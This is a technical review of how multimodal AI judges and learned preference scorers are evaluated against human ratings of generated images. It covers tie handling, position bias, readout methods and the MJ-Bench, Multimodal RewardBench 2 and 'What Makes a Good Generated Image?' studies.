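Most grading instructions call for a whole-number score, and two images of similar quality often get the same one. In the invented example below, people prefer image A in every pair. The judge's underlying score is a decimal, but the judge outputs the nearest whole number.

| Pair | Impression of A | Impression of B | Written ratings | Result with decimals | Result with whole numbers |
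|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.1 | 7 and 7 | right | tie |
| 2 | 8.3 | 7.9 | 8 and 8 | right | tie |
| 3 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 7 and 5 | right | right |
| 4 | 7.7 | 6.3 | 8 and 6 | right | right |
| 5 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 6 and 6 | wrong | tie |

A continuous scorer with these impressions would have no ties and an accuracy of 80%. The whole-number judge has an accuracy of 40% if ties count as errors, 70% if they earn half a point, and 100% if the researcher drops them. As in Deutsch and colleagues' example, which of the two has the higher accuracy depends on how ties are counted.

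Averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities, can often recover the decimals. Suppose the judge gives "7" a probability of 0.6 and "8" a probability of 0.4 for one image, and 0.9 and 0.1 for another. It would most likely write 7 for both, but the expected ratings are 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.4 and 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 8 = 7.1. The same method works with verbal grades. *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Q-Align, another model for rating images, computes the probability of each grade and averages over the grades.

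### Single-image scoring against pairwise comparison

Li and colleagues ran the same judges in both formats and measured how often they chose the same image as people did. The text-to-image pairs came from the GenAI-Bench collection of user votes, not Lin and colleagues' dataset of the same name. UnifiedReward in the table is Qwen3-VL-8B fine-tuned for judging.

| Judge | Single-image scoring | Pairwise comparison |
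|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.1% | 60.5% |
| GLM 4.6V Flash | 48.2% | 54.7% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 50.7% | 61.9% |
| UnifiedReward | 64.2% | 67.0% |

The gain was larger on a set of edited images, where pairwise comparison raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 58.3% to 83.7%. Li and colleagues report that under single-image scoring, 23.5% of the pairs in this set were ties and 18.2% were wrong. With half a point for each tie, the 58.3% becomes about 70%, so almost half of the improvement comes from counting ties as errors. They do not give the share of ties for the text-to-image pairs. If it was similar, half credit would raise Qwen3-VL-8B's score on those pairs from 49.1% to about 61% and remove its entire gain from pairwise comparison.

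Chang and colleagues' results also suggest that much of the gap comes from rounding. They used the same Qwen3-VL-8B but computed expected ratings from the token probabilities. Single-image scoring then ordered 79.6% of pairs as people did, compared with 80.4% for pairwise comparison in both orders. Pairwise comparison still helped with close calls, agreeing with people 4.8 percentage points more often when the expected ratings differed by less than half a point. When they differed by two points or more, the two methods did almost equally well.

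GenArena's pairwise verdicts were also more repeatable than its single-image scores, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 compared with 0.73 over five runs on GenAI-Bench. In Li and colleagues' most striking result, a pairwise ranking of seven image editors had a correlation of 0.86 with LMArena, a public leaderboard based on human votes, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by single-image scores. This is weaker evidence for pairwise comparison because the judge changed along with the format. The single-image scores came from GPT-4.1, mostly as published in other papers, and the pairwise verdicts came from Qwen3-VL-8B.

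Pairwise judges can also produce ties if the instruction allows them. GenArena's judge, when allowed to, declared a tie on nearly 40% of the pairs where people saw a winner, which Li and colleagues call "laziness bias". Forcing a choice raised accuracy across all the pairs where people saw a winner from 54.9% to 83.9%. If the judge's other verdicts stayed the same, it got about three quarters of the former ties right. When ties were allowed, about 89% of the winners it named were correct. The ties were therefore harder pairs, though the judge could still usually pick the right image. Someone who wants only reliable verdicts might prefer to allow ties.

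### Position bias and asking twice

A judge that always picks the first image scores exactly 50% when a researcher shows it every pair in both orders, because it is right once and wrong once on each pair. A judge that flips a coin also averages 50%. The researcher can tell them apart by comparing the two answers for each pair, since the first judge always picks a different image when the order is swapped and the coin-flipper does so half the time on average. If each pair were shown only once, with the better image first, the judge that always picks the first image would score 100%.

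Image order affects some judges much more than others. On 729 MJ-Bench pairs, Chang and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B picked the image people preferred 86.6% of the time when that image came first and 45.1% when it came second. Swapping the images must therefore change the verdict on at least 41.5% of pairs. All five of their judges favoured the first image, one of them by only 7 points. *EditReward* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 55.3% when the better image was always on the left and 50.2% when it was always on the right.

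Newer models also show position bias. In Huang and colleagues' tests on edited images, swapping the order changed 60.9% of Qwen3.5-Plus's verdicts, compared with 10.5% when the same request was repeated. The bias also affects tasks other than judging. *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent in about 25% of cases when the order of the images changed.

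Part of the bias may be a preference for a label. When Qwen3-VL-8B chose among three images, it picked the last one, labelled 3, in 45% of sets. Chang and colleagues then reversed the labels without moving the images. The model picked the last image, now labelled 1, in 19% of sets and the first image, now labelled 3, in 66%.

Randomly shuffling the image order stops the bias from consistently favouring one generator, but it turns the bias into random error without improving individual verdicts. The usual remedy is to ask twice with the order swapped and accept a winner only if both answers agree. GenArena does this and records a tie if they disagree. Huang and colleagues point out that this filters out unstable verdicts without resolving them. With Qwen3.5-Plus, fewer than 40% of verdicts would remain.

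Adding the judge's log-odds from both orders keeps more information than the agreement rule. The log-odds of an answer are log(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. Suppose the judge's real preference for image A adds 0.5 to A's log-odds, and coming first adds 1.2 to the log-odds of whichever image is shown first. A's log-odds are then 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7 when A comes first and 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7 when B does. The agreement rule would record a tie because each image wins once, but the log-odds sum to 1.0, so A wins. The advantage of coming first cancels out, provided it is the same size in both orders. On the MJ-Bench pairs, adding the log-odds raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 65.8% for one random order to 70.1%.

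Chang and colleagues also had Qwen3-VL-8B pick the best of nine images that one generator made for the same prompt. The last column shows how much of the possible improvement in human ratings each method achieved, where 0% means picking at random and 100% means always picking the image people rated highest.

| Method | Requests for nine images | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| All images at once | 1 | 27.6% |
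| Single-image scoring, expected ratings | 9 | 31.0% |
| Pairs in one order | 36 | 30.7% |
| Pairs in both orders, counting votes | 72 | 35.1% |
| Pairs in both orders, adding log-odds | 72 | 38.0% |

Pairwise comparison in one order did no better than single-image scoring, which cost a quarter as much. Comparing images helped here only after correcting for position.

### The same model, read out differently

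The readout and the model are separate choices. Gemini Flash, which Wiles and colleagues used to compute VQAScore, can also write a rating or pick a winner. Chang and colleagues computed a similar score with Qwen3-VL, but asked whether the image matches the prompt well and has high overall quality, so the probability of "yes" reflects looks as well as faithfulness. This method also avoids the label preference, because the judge answers about each image separately and doesn't choose a numbered label.

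A developer can also replace the model's written answer with a small network that outputs one number, as Zhou and colleagues did with Phi-3.5-vision, a general multimodal model. They trained it on preference pairs, which made it a learned preference scorer, as Ma and colleagues had done with Qwen2-VL for HPSv3. When a paper reports that "GPT-4o" or "Qwen3-VL" agrees with people at a certain rate, the figure therefore describes one combination of model, instruction and readout. Outsiders cannot use some combinations. The one closed model that Chang and colleagues checked returned only text, so they could not obtain expected ratings or add up log-odds.

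## Agreement with human raters, compared directly

Most of the accuracy figures given so far for learned preference scorers come from their makers' own test sets, where each scorer has an advantage. Two benchmarks test scorers and prompted judges on the same pairs. MJ-Bench dates from 2024, when GPT-4o was among the newest judges. Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2) appeared in January 2026 and uses images from newer generators.

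### The MJ-Bench pairs

*MJ-BENCH* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on faithfulness, image defects, safety and demographic bias. A later version, *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2025), adds composition and visualization and reaches the same main conclusions. The figures below are from the 2024 version.

The faithfulness pairs come from the three datasets behind PickScore, HPS v2 and ImageReward, so people had already judged them. An open multimodal model, LLaVA-NeXT-34B, checked every image for wrong objects, attributes, actions, counts and positions. Chen and colleagues kept a pair if the image people rejected had an error that the preferred image lacked, and then reviewed the pairs by hand. This left 724 pairs, including 250 about objects, 75 about positions and only 55 about counts.

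The scorers may have trained on some of these pairs, because the pairs are not described as coming only from the datasets' test portions. Even if the scorers did not see these pairs, they learned from the same generators and annotators.

The selection also leaves out every pair in which people preferred the less faithful image. A scorer that favours looks would go wrong on those pairs, so MJ-Bench probably overstates the accuracy of such scorers. General attractiveness does not seem to reveal the correct answers, though. LAION's aesthetic predictor, which never receives the prompt, got 52.7% of the untied pairs right.

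### How ties reverse the ranking

The scorers rated each image separately, and Chen and colleagues counted a win only if the two scores differed by more than a threshold. GPT-4o and the other closed models received both images at once. The first two columns of figures are from Chen and colleagues. The other two are calculated from them and are approximate, because the published figures are averages over the five kinds of error.

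| Judge | Ties left out | Ties as errors | Implied share of ties | Ties as half right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 69.0% | 67.2% | 3% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4V | 67.0% | 66.1% | 1% | 66.8% |
| HPS v2.1 | 70.1% | 47.3% | 33% | 63.6% |
| PickScore | 64.6% | 58.8% | 9% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 61.5% | 2% | 62.3% |
| ImageReward | 64.7% | 50.9% | 21% | 61.6% |
| CLIP | 59.5% | 38.1% | 36% | 56.1% |

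When ties are left out, HPS v2.1 is the best judge in the table and GPT-4o does worse than all three preference scorers. When ties count as errors, HPS v2.1 is second worst and GPT-4o does better than all three. The rankings change because about a third of the pairs were ties for HPS v2.1 and almost none were for GPT-4o.

If each tie counts as half a point, the three preference scorers and GPT-4o all score between 61.6% and 63.6%. The margin of error on 724 pairs is about 3.5 points either way, so MJ-Bench does not show that any of the four judges faithfulness better than the others. Gemini Ultra does look better than GPT-4o.

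Half credit probably understates the scorers' accuracy slightly. In practice, a user can pick the image with the higher score without applying a threshold, and that choice would likely be right slightly more than half the time when the scores are close.

Chen and colleagues found that HPS v2.1's accuracy drops sharply as the threshold for a tie rises, while PickScore separates the images by wider margins. They interpret this as noise in HPS v2.1 and confidence in PickScore. But the size of a gap also depends on the scorer's scale. Scores of 0.281 and 0.274 tie under a threshold of 0.01, but multiplying both by 100 would break the tie without changing which image the scorer prefers. Unless the threshold is adjusted to each scorer's scale, the number of ties is weak evidence of confidence.

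Some reported results also cannot be right as described. If ties count as errors, excluding them cannot lower accuracy, yet Claude 3 Opus falls from 57.1% with ties to 55.9% without them, and Qwen-VL-Chat, an open model, falls from 52.1% to 31.6%.

### Defects, safety and demographic bias

To produce images with defects, Chen and colleagues blurred 700 good images and had a model repaint part of a face, limb or object in another 421 so that the part came out distorted.

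The safety set has roughly 570 pairs. Some pair an image made from a violent or disgusting prompt with one made from the same prompt after the worst word or two were removed. Others pair an image containing nudity with a version in which a model painted clothing over it.

The demographic test uses image editing to create versions of a person in a given occupation or field of study that vary in age, race, gender, nationality or religion. A fair judge should score all versions equally, so the test measures the share of pairs whose scores differ by less than a threshold.

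| Judge | Defects, ties left out | Defects, ties as errors | Safety, ties left out | Safety, ties as errors | Equal demographic scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7% | 97.6% | 100.0% | 35.3% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4V | 96.5% | 90.4% | 97.6% | 26.5% | 79.0% |
| HPS v2.1 | 93.5% | 67.3% | 41.3% | 18.8% | 55.0% |
| PickScore | 89.6% | 83.8% | 42.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% |
| ImageReward | 81.8% | 63.5% | 38.7% | 24.9% | 40.9% |
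| Aesthetic predictor | 92.5% | 69.6% | 53.6% | 27.0% | 61.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.6% | 12.4% | 50.2% | 24.8% | 83.7% |

GPT-4o almost never missed a defect. But blur makes up more than 60% of this set, and the aesthetic predictor also does well on it, so the result is better evidence that GPT-4o can detect obvious damage than that it can detect the subtler mistakes of a good generator.

On safety, GPT-4o was right every time it named a winner, but it named one for only about a third of the pairs. When ties count as errors, it therefore scores below PickScore, which picked the unsafe image more often than the safe one. All three preference scorers are below 50% even when ties are excluded. This is only partly a fault in the scorers, because Chen and colleagues gave the prompted judges instructions about safety, while a scorer receives only a prompt and an image. For 177 of the pairs, a model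 had written the prompt to make the unsafe image look like the right answer, so a scorer that picks that image may just be matching the prompt.

A judge can do well on the demographic measure by failing to tell images apart. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, has the most equal scores in the table but is close to guessing on defects and safety. GPT-4V's 79.0% is more meaningful because GPT-4V also does well on the other tests. PickScore's 31.0% is a concern for anyone who uses it to filter pictures of people.

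### Image order and rating scale

Chen and colleagues also swapped the image order for three open models. InternVL-Chat 1.5 agreed with people on 75.8% of faithfulness pairs when the preferred image came first and 34.8% when it came second. Qwen-VL-Chat showed the opposite pattern, with 31.1% and 73.0%. Idefics2's agreement was consistent but low, at 32.6% in both orders.

The main results for these models average the two orders, but Chen and colleagues give no comparison of the two orders for GPT-4o. Its score of 61.5% also appears in the rating-scale experiment, where the open models' figures are for the preferred image shown first. This suggests that they tested GPT-4o in only one order, in which case position bias could have raised or lowered its score.

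The experiment on scales compared number ranges with verbal grades from "Extremely Poor" to "Outstanding". Both versions of the benchmark conclude that judges generally do better with words. The faithfulness results don't support this very well. Only four of the 15 judges did better with five verbal grades than with a scale from 0 to 10, and all four closed models did worse with the verbal grades. Average accuracy was 35.6% with the five grades and 37.6% with 0 to 10.

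Scales of 0 to 1, 0 to 5 and 0 to 100 gave lower averages, between 30% and 32%. GPT-4o stayed between 56% and 64% on every scale. InternVL-Chat scored 27.6% on a scale of 0 to 5, 75.8% on a scale of 0 to 10, and 18.9% with ten verbal grades. The images were the same, so differences that large probably come from how the model handles the answer format.

### Training a generator on each judge's choices

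Agreement on a fixed set of pairs is useful only if it predicts how well a judge works in practice. Chen and colleagues therefore trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 separately on the choices of six judges. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which shifts the generator toward images like the chosen one and away from images like the rejected one. People then ranked the six generators on 100 prompts for each topic, with lower ranks being better.

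| Judge used for training | Average rank, faithfulness | Average rank, safety | Average rank, demographic bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 | 2.35 | 2.39 | 2.21 |
| GPT-4o | 2.50 | 1.89 | 2.10 |
| Gemini Ultra | 2.54 | 1.64 | 2.44 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.62 | 2.10 | 2.86 |
| GPT-4V | 2.68 | 1.94 | 2.57 |
| InternVL-Chat 1.5 | 3.05 | 2.35 | 2.70 |

HPS v2.1 came first on faithfulness and last on safety. Its first place fits its accuracy without ties much better than its 47.3% accuracy with ties. However, its overall lead on faithfulness is small and comes from the images made with different noise. When all six generators started from the same random noise, Gemini Ultra (2.15) and GPT-4o (2.16) were slightly ahead of HPS v2.1 (2.21). Stable Diffusion 1.5 is close to the generators HPS v2.1 learned from, so the result may not carry over to a newer generator.

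### Multimodal RewardBench 2

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test with newer images. Its 1,000 text-to-image pairs use prompts from five existing benchmarks and images from generators such as GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Three professional annotators rated their overall preference for each pair on a seven-point scale, without knowing which generator had made which image. The prompts test composition, reasoning and text rendering, so faithfulness probably matters a lot in these preferences.

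The prompted judges in the table saw every pair in both orders and received detailed criteria. Each of their two verdicts counts separately.

| Judge | Kind | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | prompted judge | 50.4% |
| CLIPScore | image-text similarity | 51.0% |
| ImageReward | learned preference scorer | 54.0% |
| HPS v2 | learned preference scorer | 54.7% |
| VQAScore | question-based metric | 58.3% |
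| PickScore | learned preference scorer | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | prompted judge | 59.4% |
| UnifiedReward | preference-trained model | 59.8% |
| HPSv3 | learned preference scorer | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o | prompted judge | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | prompted judge | 64.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | prompted judge | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | prompted judge | 70.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | prompted judge | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | prompted judge | 74.4% |

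With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is about three points either way, so GPT-4o, HPSv3, PickScore and VQAScore are too close to rank, much as GPT-4o and the scorers were on MJ-Bench. The gap between these four and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro is far too large to be chance. Hu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is no longer suitable for evaluating the newest generators, although many benchmarks still rely on it.

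Size alone does not explain the differences between prompted judges. Qwen3-VL-235B, the largest open model tested, scored 62.0%, slightly less than the 32B version.

Taking the majority of nine verdicts from the same judge, instead of a single verdict, raised accuracy by only about one point for GPT and Gemini models and not at all for Qwen3-VL. These results cover all four of the benchmark's tasks, which also include image editing, mixed text-and-image answers and visual reasoning. Voting would have removed many of the mistakes if they were mostly random, but these judges tend to repeat them.

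On the reasoning task, the judges show a clear bias toward answers that contain pictures. GPT-5 was right in 88.2% of cases where the better answer had a picture and the worse one was text only, and in 38.9% of cases where the text-only answer was better. The gap for Gemini 3 Pro was 17.9 points.

### Readout and training on one backbone

Hu and colleagues list four of these judges under the same backbone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the prompted model (50.4%), VQAScore (58.3%), UnifiedReward (59.8%) and HPSv3 (60.2%). The HPSv3 entry is wrong, because Ma and colleagues built it on the older Qwen2-VL-7B. It therefore doesn't belong in a same-backbone comparison of how much difference comes from the way a score is read from the model and how much from preference training.

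The cleanest comparison is between the prompted model and VQAScore, which uses no preference data yet scores 7.9 points higher than the prompted model's written verdicts. UnifiedReward, which was trained on preferences, scores only 1.5 points higher than VQAScore, within the margin of error. Most of the 9.4-point difference between the prompted model and UnifiedReward can therefore be achieved without preference training, although Hu and colleagues credit preference training with all of it.

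Preference training may contribute more than 1.5 points, because it may be what makes a small model's written verdicts usable. UnifiedReward can also write its verdicts, as it did in Li and colleagues' tests of single-image scoring and pairwise comparison. Separating the effect of training from that of the readout would require a fourth case, a preference-trained version of the same model read out through the probability of "yes". Switching to VQAScore changes the readout, but it also narrows the question to faithfulness and removes position bias, which alone could explain a score as close to 50% as Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

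Comparing the CLIP-based scorers gives a rougher estimate of the effect of training. PickScore scores 7.6 points higher than CLIPScore, and HPS v2 scores 3.7 points higher; all three have similar readouts. Hu and colleagues include ImageReward in this group, but it uses BLIP.

Written verdicts can agree with human raters more often than numerical scores do. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) tested both methods with the same 32-billion-parameter model on all four MMRB2 tasks. The model's written verdicts averaged 64.6%, while scores from a probe, a small predictor attached to the model's internal activity, averaged 59.9%. The larger model seems able to express in writing what the 7B model can't.

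A model can be much less accurate when it writes a rating for each image separately than when it compares two images. On the text-to-image pairs, *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports 59.4% accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B with pairwise comparison and 26.5% with single-image scoring. It also reports 58.0% for single-image scoring, which is probably the accuracy without ties. If so, more than half of the pairs had tied ratings, and these ties account for nearly all of the gap.

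### What the selection of pairs does to the scores

Hu and colleagues removed easy pairs before any annotator saw them. Nine prompted judges compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped a pair if at least 90% of the verdicts agreed (at least 17 of 18). The nine judges included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but not Gemini 3 Pro, the Qwen3-VL models or the scorers.

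This puts the nine judges at a disadvantage. Suppose two judges are each right on 80% of all pairs, and the filter removes half of them. A judge that took part in the filter agreed with the others on nearly all the removed pairs, so it might be right on 95% of those and only 65% of the rest. A judge that did not take part might be right on 85% of the removed pairs and 75% of the rest. On the remaining pairs, the second judge would appear ten points better, although the two are equally good overall.

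The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody knows how large the effect is for any particular judge. Its direction still helps in reading the results:

- GPT-5's lead over the scorers is safe, since the filter worked against GPT-5.
- Gemini 3 Pro's lead of 3.9 points over GPT-5 is less certain.
- GPT-4o may be somewhat better than HPSv3 and PickScore on ordinary pairs, even though they are level here.
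- The gain from Qwen2.5-VL-7B's written verdicts to VQAScore is probably smaller than 7.9 points. The filter removed most of the pairs on which all the judges, including this weak one, had agreed.

Hu and colleagues compare the judges with human accuracy above 90%, and their annotators agreed on 95.3% of the text-to-image pairs. But they had already discarded pairs with widely differing ratings, an average rating near the middle or a tied majority vote. This filtering removed about half of the annotated pairs across the three image-generation tasks. If annotators had agreed on 65% of the discarded pairs, agreement on the full set would have been about 80%. The 95.3% agreement shows that the remaining labels are reliable, so few of the judges' errors are likely to be errors in the labels. It doesn't show that people would agree with each other 95% of the time on unfiltered pairs.

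The MMRB2 prompts also limit the results. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reused 791 of them to evaluate trained generators and found smaller gains than on its main test set. It attributes the difference to the MMRB2 prompts being generally simpler than real users' requests.

### Two images from the same generator

Every one of the five best judges agreed with people more often when the two images came from different generators.

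| Judge | Same generator | Different generators | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.4% | 79.7% | 9.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 73.4% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 75.6% | 8.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.6% | 71.4% | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.1% | 71.0% | 11.9 |

Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to generators' differing abilities, which often make one image clearly better, whereas two images from the same generator differ only in details. A shared preference among people and judges for a certain generator's style could add to the gap, because the judge would get those pairs right without checking the details.

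The lower figures matter more for best-of-N selection, which keeps the image the judge ranks highest out of N, and for training on a judge's scores. Both compare images from one generator, whereas a leaderboard compares different generators. For these two uses, the relevant agreement figure for Qwen3-VL-32B is 59%.

Even so, using judges to select among candidate images can improve results. Hu and colleagues generated eight candidates for each prompt and had each of seven prompted judges pick a winner in a knockout tournament. With GPT-5 as the judge, FLUX's score on GenAI-Bench, a test of faithfulness, rose from 73% to 79%. Judges with higher MMRB2 accuracy also tended to pick better candidates, with a Pearson correlation above 0.8 for every task and generator.

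This is reasonable evidence that the benchmark measures something useful, but each correlation rests on at most seven judges. Also, the benchmarks' own metrics, rather than people, graded the winners, so a judge that misses the same flaws as a metric would get credit for doing so. Hu and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which often serve as graders. The experiment included no learned preference scorers, so it doesn't show how well PickScore or HPSv3 would do at the same job.

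### Why the scorers fall behind

Hu and colleagues suggest that the scorers suffer from distribution shift, meaning that the images they now judge differ from those they were trained on. Several of them were trained on images from the Stable Diffusion 2.1 era, which look different from today's.

Ma and colleagues' results seem to support this at first. Their HPSv3 test set is newer than the HPS v2 test set and includes images from newer generators.

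| Judge | HPS v2 test set | HPSv3 test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 65.1% | 48.6% | 16.5 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 76.8% | 59.9% | 16.9 |
| ImageReward | 74.0% | 58.6% | 15.4 |
| PickScore | 79.8% | 65.6% | 14.2 |
| HPS v2 | 83.3% | 65.3% | 18.0 |
| HPSv3 | 85.4% | 76.9% | 8.5 |

All the older scorers drop by 14 to 18 points. But CLIP, which was never trained on preference pairs, drops just as much, and even HPSv3 loses 8.5 points on its own test set. So the newer pairs may just be harder, or their annotators may have judged differently.

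Ma and colleagues trained a CLIP version on the new data, but it scored only 63.5% on the HPSv3 test set, slightly below HPS v2, which was trained only on the old data. Old training images therefore can't fully explain why CLIP scorers judge newer images poorly.

Comparing the scorers with prompted judges helps separate difficulty from shift. The table takes the scorers' results from Ma and colleagues and from Hu and colleagues, and the prompted judges' results from *AutoRubric-T2I*, which may not use exactly the same test pairs or treat ties the same way.

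| Judge | Pick-a-Pic | HPSv3 test set | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 70.5% | 65.6% | 58.6% |
| HPSv3 | 72.8% | 76.9% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 63.8% | 62.6% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3% | 65.6% | 70.8% |

HPSv3's agreement with human raters is 11 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash's on HPSv3's own test set, but more than 10 points lower on MMRB2. The prompted judges' agreement did not drop on MMRB2, so the benchmark isn't simply harder. Something about it differs from the data the learned scorers were trained on.

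Unfamiliar images may not explain the learned scorers' results on MMRB2. HPSv3 trained on images from FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, close relatives of some of the generators in MMRB2, and still scored only 1.6 points higher than PickScore. The prompts and raters also changed. If MMRB2's raters cared more about spelling or the number of objects than HPSv3's raters did, only the prompted judges could adjust, because they received detailed criteria.

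*HPSv3++* (2026), which retrains HPSv3 on newer images, makes the strongest case for distribution shift. It reports that HPSv3's scores for images from the same prompt varied less for Qwen-Image, a generator it never trained on, than for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with standard deviations of 2.79 and 3.53. Training on Qwen-Image pairs doubled the first figure to 5.63 and hardly changed the second. However, a wider spread does not necessarily mean better judgment, and the original spread may have been narrower for Qwen-Image because its images are more alike.

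The accuracy figures are more informative. On pairs of Qwen-Image pictures, the original HPSv3 agreed with people on 74.5% of judgments about looks and 73.3% about faithfulness, not far below the 76.9% on its own test set. The first two figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers discarded any pair on which HPSv3 and Qwen3-VL-32B both disagreed with the annotators. The retrained scorer reached 79.1% on looks and 88.1% on faithfulness. Most of the improvement is in faithfulness. The new data had separate labels for faithfulness and looks, which the old data lacked, and these may have helped as much as the newer images.

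Preference training can also produce a strong judge on MMRB2 itself, given a suitable model. *MJ1* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a judge that checks its reasoning against the images and uses only three billion parameters at a time. It reported the best result on the benchmark as of March 2026, ahead of much larger models.

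## Which qualities of an image drive the overall rating

A judge that agrees with people about which image is better may still weigh an image's qualities differently than they do. MJ-Bench can't be used to detect this because it tests faithfulness, defects and safety on different pairs. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) had people and judges rate the same pairs on several qualities.

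### Seven ratings for each pair

The images came from about 15 open generators, most of them versions of Stable Diffusion XL. The prompts came from PartiPrompts, a public collection. More than 40 AI researchers compared about 30 pairs each, or roughly 1,200 pairs in total. They saw the prompt and both images on one screen and said which image was better on each of these:

- **Aesthetics:** which image looks better.
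- **Artifacts:** sparkles or unfinished patches left by the generator. Deformed objects do not count.
- **Anatomy:** the shape of bodies and objects, including missing parts.
- **Composition:** whether things are in the right place and number.
- **Objects:** whether the things in the prompt are there.
- **Style:** style and colour.
- **Overall.**

Each answer had five levels, from "image 1 significantly better" to "image 2 significantly better", with a tie in the middle. Raters could also mark a quality as not relevant, which they often did for style when the prompt didn't name one.

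The prompted judges were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Pixtral 12B, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They saw both images and answered about one quality per request, using the same five levels but without the "not relevant" option. They had to give the verdict before the explanation, as in VIEScore. PickScore, HPS v2, ImageReward and VQAScore scored each image separately, and Parthasarathy and colleagues compared these scores with human judgments only for the overall rating.

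### Overall agreement

| Judge | Pearson correlation with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.498 | 0.164 |
| GPT-4o | 0.461 | 0.176 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.407 | 0.140 |
| HPS v2 | 0.398 | 0.133 |
| ImageReward | 0.398 | 0.128 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.362 | 0.071 |
| VQAScore | 0.356 | 0.110 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.286 | 0.063 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.140 | 0.045 |

PickScore has the highest correlation and GPT-4o the highest kappa. With about 1,200 pairs, each correlation has a margin of error of up to about 0.05, so PickScore and GPT-4o are roughly level, as they were on MJ-Bench and MMRB2. PickScore may have had an advantage because its training images came from similar generators. VQAScore had a disadvantage because it measures faithfulness, and comparing it with the composition or objects ratings would have suited it better.

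The kappas look very low, partly because "slightly better" counts as a full disagreement with "significantly better". Parthasarathy and colleagues also don't explain how they converted the scorers' decimal outputs into five levels. They say only that the image with the higher score wins.

Suppose people use each of the five levels for a fifth of the pairs. Suppose also that a scorer picks the right winner whenever there is one, but never declares a tie, and its verdict always counts as "slightly better". It matches the exact level on 40% of pairs, compared with 20% by chance, so kappa is (0.40 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.25. The Pearson correlation would be 0.85. A kappa of 0.164 may therefore reflect the conversion more than it reflects PickScore, and the correlations are the better guide for the scorers.

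Using the tie option differently from people can also lower a prompted judge's kappa. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) had people and three multimodal judges compare images for how strongly they show a given value. The human majority answered "about the same" for 30 of 60 pairs, while the judges' majority did so for only 5. The judges' majority had a kappa of 0.15 with the human majority, even though it chose the same image in 22 of the 30 pairs where people saw a difference. In contrast, the judge that Li and colleagues tested declared far too many ties.

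### How reliable the human ratings are

Only one person rated each pair, so it is hard to say how well a judge could possibly do. Parthasarathy and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha well above zero for all seven ratings, but they computed it over all the ratings that each generator received. It can therefore show that raters tended to agree about which generators are good, but not that two people would agree about a particular pair.

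The raters were also all AI researchers, who probably notice generator flaws more than most people do. Two checks suggest that this did not distort the results much. The generators' ranking by overall rating correlated at 0.87 with their ranking on ImgSys, a public site where visitors vote on generated images. Parthasarathy and colleagues also had college students rate some of the pairs. The students' ratings correlated with the researchers' at 0.75 to 0.88, with a kappa of 0.34 to 0.70, depending on the quality being rated.

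The student ratings also give the best available estimate of how well people agree with each other. GPT-4o's correlation with the researchers is 0.461 overall and no higher than 0.501 on any single quality. If Parthasarathy and colleagues compared the students with the researchers pair by pair, the judges agree with the researchers much less than the students do, although they write that the judges "align well with humans" on the overall rating.

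### What the overall rating goes with

Parthasarathy and colleagues then correlated the seven ratings with each other, separately for people, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

People's overall ratings correlated strongly with every quality except objects. The image people preferred overall was usually the one they rated higher on aesthetics, but not reliably the one with more of the requested objects. Among the separate qualities, composition correlated strongly with objects, while aesthetics correlated more weakly with style, as did anatomy with artifacts.

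GPT-4o's overall ratings also followed its aesthetics ratings, but its ratings of the individual qualities were almost unrelated to one another. Unlike people's overall ratings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were closely related to its ratings of objects. Its aesthetics ratings were also related to its anatomy ratings, and its composition ratings to its objects ratings.

A judge that rates images on different qualities than people do can still agree with them often on one set of images, then much less on another. Suppose a person always picks the better-looking image, and a judge always picks the one with more of the requested objects. If the same image wins on both counts in 75 of 100 pairs, they agree 75% of the time. On a new set where the better-looking image has fewer of the requested objects in half the pairs, they agree only 50% of the time.

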